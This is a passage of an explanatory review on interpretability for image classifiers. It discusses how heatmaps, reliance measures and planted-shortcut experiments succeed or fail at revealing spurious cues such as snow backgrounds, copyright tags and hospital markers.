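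Someone could instead run the deletion test on the one heatmap in question. The resulting curve would show only how the model's score for that prediction responded to one series of altered images. It would not show that deleting regions in another order, or replacing them with something else, gives the same result. A method can also optimize the test score directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that searches for the ranking of regions with the best insertion and deletion result, and it checks how the test scores change with different replacements. A high test score for such a heatmap shows mainly that the search worked under the chosen replacement. For any method, a good test score supports ranking it against other methods under one protocol, but does not guarantee that a particular heatmap is faithful.

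## How much a model relies on an image region

Even a faithful heatmap may not show how much a model relies on a region. A patch's brightness also depends on how the software scales the colours, what unit the attributions have, what replaces a removed region, and which other regions are visible at the time. To measure reliance directly, researchers usually change a region or feature and record how the model's output changes.

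### Why colours are not amounts

Many programs rescale each heatmap so that its highest attribution gets the brightest colour. Suppose LIME gives the snow a weight of 0.60 and the muzzle 0.20 in one photo, and 0.03 and 0.01 in another. Dividing each map by its maximum turns both pairs into 1.00 and 0.33, so the two heatmaps look the same, although the snow's weight is 20 times as large in the first photo.

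Printing the numbers beside the colours would solve this problem, but numbers from different methods are in different units. A LIME weight is a difference between average scores, while a gradient is a rate of change per unit of brightness.

"Score" can also mean either the raw number a model computes for a class or the softmax score derived from it. Suppose a model chooses between "wolf" and "husky", the raw number for "wolf" is higher by 2, and removing the snow lowers the "wolf" number by 2. The softmax score for "wolf" then falls from 0.88 to 0.50. If the lead were 6 instead, it would fall only from 0.998 to 0.982. If removing the snow lowered both raw numbers by 2, the softmax score would not change, although an attribution for the raw "wolf" number would show a large effect.

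### Necessity, sufficiency and shared credit

Interactions between regions cause a problem that better units can't fix. For example, a photo of a wolf might have two regions that matter to a classifier, snow and pine trees. The classifier gives the whole photo a "wolf" score of 1 and a blank image a score of 0.

Suppose the classifier gives a score of 1 when either the snow or the trees are present. Removing the snow then leaves the score at 1, because the trees are still there, but adding the snow alone to a blank image raises the score from 0 to 1. If the score is instead 1 only when both are present, removing the snow lowers it from 1 to 0, and adding the snow alone to a blank image leaves it at 0.

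Shapley values and LIME with a wide kernel give each region ½ in both cases. With two regions and a blank-image score of 0, both methods compute

credit for snow = ½ · f(snow alone) + ½ · [f(both) − f(trees alone)]

The first half measures sufficiency, which is how much of the score the snow produces by itself. The second half measures necessity, which is how much of the score disappears without the snow. The credit is the average of the two, so nobody can recover either value from the credit alone.

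| Classifier | Score with snow alone | Drop when snow is removed | Credit for snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either region suffices | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both regions are necessary | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Each region adds half | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If snow is sufficient for "wolf", the classifier will find wolves in empty snowfields, and if snow is necessary, it will miss wolves on grass. A developer can't tell from a credit of ½ whether to expect either error.

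Running the classifier on the photo with both regions, snow alone, trees alone, and neither (blank) would show how it relies on the two together. The interaction, f(both) − f(snow alone) − f(trees alone) + f(blank), is −1 when either region suffices, +1 when the classifier needs both, and 0 when each adds half. But a photo with 60 superpixels has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples to test, so most measurements of reliance test one chosen feature.

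### Removing a cue from one photo

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure necessity for a single prediction. If z_c is the raw number for the class that the network predicted, the reliance on a cue is

Δ = z_c(photo) − z_c(photo without the cue)

A large Δ doesn't necessarily mean the label changes, since the class may still have the highest score without the cue. The experiments used two benchmarks made of composite images, so one component could be changed while the rest stayed the same. Waterbirds has water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a second object that usually appears with a certain type of car.

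They also reported how often the cues misled two standard networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. With ordinary training, the networks on average correctly classified 98.1% of Waterbirds images in which the background fitted the label, but only 75.8% in the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. On UrbanCars the figures were 98.3% and 47.7%. The problem was barely visible in the average accuracy, which was 96.8% on Waterbirds and 94.7% on UrbanCars.

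Wang and Lu then ran each image through the network with and without the cue. They replaced the activations at the cue's location, one layer at a time, with those from the cue-free version. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction. In 86% to 93% of cases, the replacement stopped working in later layers, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. These percentages cover only cues whose removal had clearly lowered the raw number.

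The result is a reason to be cautious about heatmaps from late layers, such as Grad-CAM's. If the effect of the snow has spread to other grid cells by those layers, Grad-CAM may highlight the husky because of information that came from the snow.

### Adding a cue to other photos

The opposite experiment adds a cue to images that the model assigns to other classes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define the spurious score of a cue for class j as

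P(the model predicts j after someone adds the cue | it did not predict j before)

If a researcher adds snow to 1,000 photos that a model doesn't label "wolf", and the model then labels 870 of them "wolf", its spurious score for snow is 0.87. Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a cue if its score for that cue was above 0.85, and as normal if all its scores were below 0.1. They could then test explanation methods on models with known shortcuts.

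The spurious score measures a strong kind of sufficiency, because the cue has to override whatever else is in the image, so it can miss weaker reliance. If adding snow raised the "wolf" score from 0.05 to 0.45 in every photo but another class still scored higher, the spurious score would be 0. It would also be 0 for a classifier that predicts "wolf" only when both snow and trees are present, if the test photos contained no trees.

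### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much models rely on backgrounds in ordinary photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, to make ImageNet-9. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photos, taken from the same class in one test set and from a random class in another. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. The table shows their results for two versions of ResNet-50. Random guessing would score 11%.

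| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The same-class backgrounds serve as a control. The ImageNet-trained network lost 13.9 points when objects were moved to backgrounds that still fitted their class, probably in large part because of rough edges and other traces of cutting and pasting. Comparing the original photos with the random backgrounds would give a drop of 19.9 points and overestimate the effect of the background's class more than threefold.

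A smaller gap does not mean better performance on unfamiliar backgrounds. The two networks were almost equally accurate on random backgrounds, but the one trained on nine classes had a larger gap because its accuracy rose more when the background matched the object. Training can still change the gap, which almost vanished when Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds.

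Networks trained only on backgrounds were right on 40% to 50% of test images. This shows that backgrounds contain information about the class, but not that an ordinary network uses it. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was right on only 17.8% of images when it saw the background alone. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict better from backgrounds alone, but they also tended to have a smaller background gap, meaning they lost less accuracy when the background was wrong.

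Xiao and colleagues also sorted individual photos. If a network labelled the full photo correctly but failed when the object had a random background, they counted the background as required. This was true of about 35% of photos for a network trained on the original ImageNet-9 images. Some of these failures must come from the cutting and pasting, and a different random background might have given a different result. They also counted a background as irrelevant whenever the object alone was enough for a correct label, even if the background alone would have been enough too.

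### Adding noise to part of a photo

A milder intervention leaves the region in place and adds noise to it. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, add random noise z to a photo x in proportion to a mask m:

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The mask is close to 1 in the chosen region and close to 0 elsewhere. The method uses noise rather than black patches because networks have rarely seen black patches in training.

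To make the masks, the researchers looked for individual units in a network that responded to recognisable features. Crowd workers judged whether each feature was part of the object (a core feature) or only tended to appear with it (a shortcut). Of 1,160 features across 232 ImageNet classes, they judged 160 to be shortcuts. The resulting data set, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images.

The clearest example is the class "drake" (a male duck), where ResNet-50 was right on 95.4% of the images. Noise on any of the shortcut regions, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the head, cut it by at most 4.6. Singla and Feizi found 34 classes in which noise on some shortcut reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core feature. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on shortcuts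 as from noise on core features.

Adding noise to a region shows how well a network performs when the region is damaged, which differs from how well it performs when the region is absent. Noise that leaves a duck's head easy to recognise may make a smooth patch of water unrecognisable. It may even make the water look like something else, adding evidence for another class. Larger masks also receive more noise in total, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends after matching the amount. The drake result is therefore good evidence that the water matters to the network, but the 41.5-point drop does not measure how much accuracy the network would lose on photos of drakes without water.

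### Using unedited photos

Another approach uses only real photos. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) sorted the photos in each ImageNet class by how strongly they showed the class's known shortcuts. For the class "otter", photos with a lot of water came first and photos of otters on land came last. Across 89 networks and 357 classes, average accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the ten lowest-ranked photos in each class than on the ten highest-ranked.

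The variance of the difference was about three times as large between classes as between networks. Wang and colleagues concluded that the training data matters more than the design of the network. The 89 networks included versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. When used without further training on ImageNet, CLIP was less accurate on photos without the shortcuts than on the other photos, but the drop was smaller than its accuracy on the other photos would predict.

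Unedited photos look natural, but the researcher can't control what else differs between them. For example, otters on land may also be further away or in unusual poses. In 15.7% of classes, accuracy was higher without the shortcut. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2% lower on the photos where the shortcut, the body of the car, was most prominent. These photos often showed a whole car, so a network that answered with a type of car described the picture reasonably well.

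Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use a similar comparison but call the result a "spuriousness score", which is easy to confuse with the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues. For a class and an attribute it is

tanh |log(accuracy with the attribute / accuracy without it)|

With accuracies of 90% and 60%, the score is 0.38. Computing the score doesn't involve adding or removing the attribute, so 0.38 doesn't mean that adding it would change 38% of labels. Because the score uses an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether the attribute helped or hurt.

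In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues tested whether a shortcut alone is sufficient for a prediction, using real photos that contain the shortcut but not the object. Hummingbirds often appear at feeders in ImageNet, and several networks predicted "hummingbird" for photos of feeders with no hummingbird. They did so even for some photos of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is one of the classes. The resulting data set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photos for each of 100 classes.

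Neuhaus and colleagues score a network by comparing these photos with ordinary test photos of the class. Their measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen hummingbird photo gets a higher "hummingbird" score than a randomly chosen photo from the shortcut set. A value of 1 means that every hummingbird photo scores higher than every shortcut photo, and lower values mean more reliance on the shortcut.

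The average over the 100 classes was 0.630 for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to images. ConvNeXt-L, a newer network, averaged 0.803 when trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and 0.943 when trained on a much larger version of ImageNet. Some shortcuts, including bird feeders, are classes of their own in the larger version, which encourages a network to distinguish them from the animals. A CLIP model, pre-trained on captioned images and fine-tuned on ImageNet by its developers, scored 0.912, so this pre-training did not remove the problem.

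A network can have a high AUC and still mislabel many images, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank. If a network gave every hummingbird a score of 0.9 and every empty feeder a score of 0.6, its AUC would be a perfect 1, but it would label every empty feeder a hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues advise care in interpreting high values. They included a photo only if at least two of four chosen networks had labelled it with the wrong class. The data set is therefore good for comparing networks on difficult cases, but it doesn't show how often they would mislabel an ordinary photo of a feeder.

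### Shuffling a feature across a data set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a general measure for any model and any group of input features. Model reliance is

MR = (average loss after switching the feature) / (average loss before)

The loss can be any non-negative measure of how bad a prediction is, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Switching means taking the feature from one example and everything else, including the correct label, from another. The feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the label. A value of 1 means accuracy doesn't depend on the feature, and a value of 2 means switching the feature doubles the loss.

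The full estimate uses every pair of different examples, which for 1,000 photos means 999,000 combinations. Fisher and colleagues also give a version that needs only 1,000 combinations, because it splits the examples into two halves and swaps the feature only between matched pairs.

The swapped backgrounds in ImageNet-9 come close to this procedure. With same-class backgrounds as the baseline, the error of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 rises from 17.7% to 23.7%, a ratio of 1.34, and that of the version trained on nine classes rises from 10.1% to 24.4%, a ratio of 2.42. Fisher and colleagues note that one could define reliance as a difference instead, and the choice can change a ranking. An increase in error from 1% to 2% is a higher ratio than one from 20% to 30%, but it adds only a tenth as many mistakes.

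Model reliance describes one fixed model. Fisher and colleagues point out that retraining without the feature, as ROAR does with pixels, would not measure that model's reliance. Because other models may be about as accurate but rely on the feature much more or much less, Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. If even the lowest value is high, good prediction within that type requires the feature. They could compute this range for linear models and some related types, but left neural networks as an open problem.

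### One prediction or a whole model

Only some of these measurements apply to a single prediction. The others are averages over a class or a data set.

| Measurement | What it mainly tests | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the raw number, Wang and Lu | Necessity | One prediction |
| Sorting photos by background, Xiao and colleagues | Necessity | One prediction, with one random background |
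| Background gap, Xiao and colleagues | Accuracy lost when the background is uninformative | A model |
| Spurious score, Adebayo and colleagues | Sufficiency against other evidence | A model |
| Noise on a region, Singla and Feizi | Sensitivity to damage | A model on one class |
| Photos with and without a shortcut, Wang and colleagues | Necessity, without an intervention | A model on one class |
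| AUC on Spurious ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues | Sufficiency without the object | A model on one class |
| Model reliance, Fisher and colleagues | Accuracy lost when the feature is uninformative | A model |

The background gap is an average over many photos, so it is weak evidence about the husky photo. A gap of 6 points could mean that the background decides the label for 6% of photos and never matters for the rest. It could also mean that changing the background corrects 10% of the labels and makes another 16% wrong. To measure how much the model relies on the background in this photo, someone would have to paste the husky onto, say, 50 backgrounds and report how the "wolf" score changes.

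### What each measurement requires

Researchers have to choose a feature before they can measure how much a model relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues planted the features they tested, and Xiao and colleagues chose backgrounds in advance. Neuhaus and colleagues searched more widely. One researcher spent about 45 seconds on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and another checked the findings. They found 322 shortcuts in 233 classes. Singla and Feizi's method, extended to all 1,000 classes, produced 630 shortcuts but missed the bird feeder as a shortcut for "hummingbird". Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss shortcuts that have no particular location in the image. A low result for every tested feature gives no information about whether the model relies on an untested one, such as a watermark.

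Measuring how much a model relies on an image region also requires changing that region in a realistic way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. In the worst group, its accuracy was 73.8% with the usual land and water backgrounds and 93.7% with plain grey. A researcher who tested only grey backgrounds would correctly conclude that the network hardly needs the background, but would not learn how often a misleading background makes it misclassify the bird.

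A model can use even an empty region as evidence. In another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, the shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of each image. They point out that a network could take a blacked-out top half for a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds, and comparing the three can show whether a result depends on the background used.

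Image generators can produce more natural scenes. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated about 152,000 realistic pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. They trained networks on some pairings of breed and setting and tested them on others. On the hardest version, no training method they tried brought ResNet-50 above 70% accuracy. But because each picture shows a newly generated dog, the comparison measures how a model responds to backgrounds overall, not how the background affects its prediction for a particular photo.

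Finally, the result depends on which images the researcher averages over. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of the objects they tested, at least one background could make the network predict the background's class. That figure is more relevant to someone who expects deliberate attacks. The much smaller background gaps were measured with randomly chosen backgrounds, so they are more useful for judging the effect of ordinary variation.

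Model reliance can change completely with the population, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a classifier labels an animal "wolf" if the image contains snow and "husky" otherwise, and three reserves each have equal numbers of wolves and huskies.

| Wolves on snow | Huskies on snow | Error before switching | Error after switching | Model reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 10 |
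| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0.53 |

The classifier uses only snow in all three reserves. In the second reserve, its model reliance on snow is 1, which means no reliance, because snow carries no information there and switching it can't make the predictions worse. Counting the labels that change would reveal the dependence, since switching the backgrounds at random would still change about half of the labels.

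## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts

To measure how much a model relies on a feature, we first have to choose the feature, and heatmaps are attractive because they might suggest one. They seem to have done so in several well-known cases, but results from controlled tests with planted shortcuts have been much less encouraging.

### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues built their deliberately bad classifier from 20 training photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They ran the photos through Google's Inception network and fitted a logistic regression to the output of one of its layers. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

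The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow labelled "husky" and a husky on snow labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

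| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students who mentioned snow at the start had also guessed at other features, and after the explanations they were much more certain. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25, a large increase even for a group of only 27. However, no control group answered the questions twice without explanations, so a second look at the photos may account for part of the increase. The students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The classifier's two mistakes were strong clues as well, since both fit the snow rule. Before seeing any explanation, 17 students already distrusted the classifier.

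The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the experiment didn't include a good wolf detector for comparison. If trust in a good detector had also fallen from 10 to 3, the explanations would have made the students more suspicious in general, but no better at recognising a bad model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study with better controls. One group saw explanations, another saw none, and a third saw uninformative heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier. The uninformative heatmaps made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions, so the benefit of real explanations can't come just from giving people something extra to look at.

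Van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, repeated the technical part of the experiment with a simpler classifier trained directly on the pixels of 20 photos. LIME marked snow as evidence for "wolf" both in a photo of a wolf and in one of a husky on snow. Changing the random seed or the replacement colour changed some of the marked patches, but LIME still highlighted the snow.

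The classifier labelled a photo of a husky without snow "husky" because there was no white area at the bottom. LIME greys out patches of the photo, which never adds white, so all the altered copies got the same label and every LIME weight was zero. LIME revealed the snow rule only in photos that contained snow, although the classifier applied the rule to every photo.

### Choosing between newsgroup classifiers

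The newsgroup experiment gives better evidence because it compared two classifiers and had an independent test of which was better. The original classifier was more accurate than the cleaned one on held-out posts but less accurate on new web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk to recruit people with basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Participants saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

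The researchers combined two explanation methods with two ways of choosing the posts, and tested each combination on 100 people. Most people picked the better classifier with every combination. LIME did better than a simpler method that removed the most influential words one at a time.

Users also did much better when an algorithm chose the posts than when the researchers drew them at random. If W_ij is the weight of word j in the explanation of post i, the algorithm gives the word an overall importance of

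I_j = √( Σ_i |W_ij| )

SP-LIME picks posts one by one, each time adding the post whose explanation contributes the greatest total importance from words not yet covered. A header word such as "Posting" matters in many posts, so the chosen explanations are very likely to include it. This works because the same word occurs in many posts, but a superpixel in one photo has no obvious counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues left the selection of photos to future work.

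The participants had to choose one of the two classifiers, so guessing would have been right half the time. The result shows that people could rank the classifiers, but not that they would have rejected the bad one if they had seen it alone. The shortcut was also easy to recognise, because "Host" and "Posting" plainly have nothing to do with atheism. This experiment also had no group without explanations, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants missed the problems in this data set even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes.

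In a further experiment, ten users marked words that the bad classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it once for each user, leaving out the words that user had marked. Five new users then did the same for each of the ten new classifiers, and another round produced 250 final classifiers. Average accuracy improved on the web pages, which the users never saw. Each final classifier took about 11 minutes of users' time. This is probably the paper's best evidence that explanations help people deal with shortcuts, because the researchers measured the improvement on new data.

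### A tag on photos of horses

The husky and newsgroup experiments used problems that the researchers already knew about. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one that nobody had noticed. The paper compares two accurate classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos. One is a deep network and the other is an older design based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image features.

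They explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a class score and passes it back through the model. Each unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_i z_ij ) R_j

where R_j is the share held by unit j in the next layer and z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. The attributions of all the pixels add up to the score. For some horse photos, the network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner. That corner contained a tag with the photo's source, often described as a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photos had one.

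The researchers then cut the tag out of the photos, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits would be convincing on their own, but the heatmap showed the researchers what to edit.

The deep network had a shortcut of its own. It needed square images, so the software padded the edges of photos, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing that the network used this padding. They found it with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which computes heatmaps for a whole set of photos, shrinks them to the same size and sorts them into clusters. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse photos,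 it found four clusters:

- horses and riders
- tags in upright photos
- tags in wide photos
- hurdles and other riding equipment

For the network's aeroplane photos, the clusters pointed to the padding, and changing the padding had a strong effect on the network's output.

A person looking through heatmaps can miss a shortcut that becomes visible when software compares many of them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises heatmaps by the kind of object or background in each segment, and reports that this detects shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, struggled with complex features and with data in which very few images broke the shortcut's pattern.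 Their results were better for correcting shortcuts that had already been identified, where methods that used explanations generally outperformed methods that did not.

### COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They suspected a shortcut before they looked at any heatmap, according to the University of Washington's computer science school, where they worked (Allen School, 2021). If all the X-rays of infected patients come from one data set and all the others from a second, a network can succeed by recognising the data set. They trained networks on data like those in published studies. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources, but much worse on images from elsewhere.

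The researchers then used heatmaps to look for the cause. Many heatmaps highlighted the letters labeling the left or right side of the body, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm, as well as or instead of the lungs. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes two checks that did not depend on heatmaps. In one, an image generator altered X-rays of uninfected patients to look like those of infected patients, and vice versa. The changes usually flipped the original networks' predictions, so the generator had changed features that the networks used. In the other, the researchers swapped the text markers between positive and negative X-rays, which confirmed that the markers affected the predictions.

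Some heatmaps did mark the lungs. Janizek warned that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems only become clear over many. A short calculation shows why. If a shortcut appears in a share p of the images, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen images is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The tag was in about a fifth of the horse photos, so ten random ones would have an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. If a shortcut appears in only 1% of images, the chance of seeing it in ten images is less than 10%, and a user would need 299 images for a 95% chance. Even these figures assume the heatmap always marks the shortcut and the user always recognises it.

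Success stories like these can't show how often heatmaps fail, because undetected shortcuts don't get published. Measuring the failure rate requires models with planted shortcuts and models without them for comparison.

### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test in 2022. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. For the shortcut models, they planted one of their three cues (the hospital tag, the stripes or the background blur) in the training images of a single class, then used the spurious score to confirm that the models relied on it. They tested four gradient-based heatmap methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation) but not LIME.

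They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index and treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods when the shortcut was the hospital tag. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

| Heatmaps compared | Better if | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut: shortcut model on tagged images, and the ideal map | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
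| Unknown shortcut: shortcut model and sound model, both on untagged images | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm: shortcut model and sound model, both on tagged images | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| False alarm: sound model on tagged images, and the ideal map | Low | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The methods marked the tag whether or not a model relied on it. For dogs, the plain gradient's heatmaps matched the ideal map slightly better for the sound models (0.76) than for the shortcut models (0.71), so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. Guided Backpropagation had the highest values throughout the table, which made it the best at marking a known tag but the worst for false alarms, as one might expect from a method whose heatmaps hardly depend on the network.

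The figures for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, they lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own guide. The shortcut models' heatmaps therefore looked different from the sound models' even on images without the tag. But two sound models can also have different heatmaps, and someone with only one network has nothing to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could not conclusively detect an unknown shortcut.

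The blurred background was difficult for explanations to reveal even when it was a known shortcut. Similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods that don't produce heatmaps. One was TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), for which a user collects images that share a feature, such as a hospital tag. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these images from others, then measures how moving in that direction changes a class score. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it didn't detect the blur. It detected the tag only if the user thought to test for it, because the scores for ordinary concepts such as "wrist" didn't show that the model relied on the tag.

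Influence functions estimate how much each training image affected the model's error on a given test image. When the test image had a tag, more of the shortcut models' top-ranked training images also had one. Again, the user would have to know to examine a tagged image.

The researchers also tried to find concepts automatically by dividing images into segments. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur. LIME depends on segmentation too, so it could easily have similar trouble, as it did with the identification codes on scanned documents.

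### Two hundred users

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess a dog-breed classifier. They told a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. Participants saw predictions either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

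| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the shortcut model only if they had been warned and shown TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method was effective without a warning, which is perhaps a little too strong. Among people who had not been warned, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. The paper reports this drop as statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was still undecided about a model with a severe defect.

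Without explanations, people rated the shortcut model as highly as the sound one. In the husky experiment, by contrast, most students distrusted the classifier before they saw an explanation. The pictures of a husky on snow and a wolf without snow had probably already led many of them to suspect that the classifier relied on snow.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than these results suggest. They first criticised the similarity measures, which barely distinguished ideal heatmaps from pure noise in a simple test. On the measure for known shortcuts, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the measure for unknown shortcuts, where lower is better, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996.

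The Explainer Divergence Score is the accuracy of a second classifier trained to do the user's job, which is to look at one explanation and decide whether it came from a shortcut model or a sound one. A score of 0.5 means the classifier found no useful information in the explanations. For each planted shortcut, the researchers who proposed the score trained 100 shortcut models and 100 sound ones on computer-drawn shapes. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and the other 30 to test it. The table shows the scores for integrated gradients on two sets of images, dSprites and 3dshapes. "Unrelated images" have no shortcut in them and belong to a class that the shortcut did not indicate.

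| Shortcut | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The results for unrelated images are surprising because a person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. Even ideal heatmaps, which mark exactly what each model used, would give no clue for these images, and they scored 0.49 on them in the simple test. The second classifier must have used some other difference between the models, which Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge people often can't perceive.

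This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. The second classifier was trained on labelled heatmaps from 70 models with the same shortcut it was meant to detect, so the shortcut was already known. A hospital that has bought one network has no such collection, and could build one only if it already suspected the shortcut. The scores also don't show whether a classifier trained to detect squares would detect a stripe. They do show that the heatmaps contain information about the shortcut, at least for simple drawings, so better tools might extract it.

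### Heatmaps that mark whatever stands out

A larger experiment also produced false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used 4,800 photos of cats and as many of dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos in one version of the data, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the 80/20 version used the watermark. Their AUC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on photos with the same 80/20 split but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the half-and-half version had an AUC of 0.89 on both sets of photos.

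The researchers applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and LRP with the settings from the horse study. For each test photo, they divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole photo. Adding the watermark raised this ratio substantially for all the networks, even those that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been linked to one of the animals in training explained at most 3%. An edge detector that used no network produced similar pictures.

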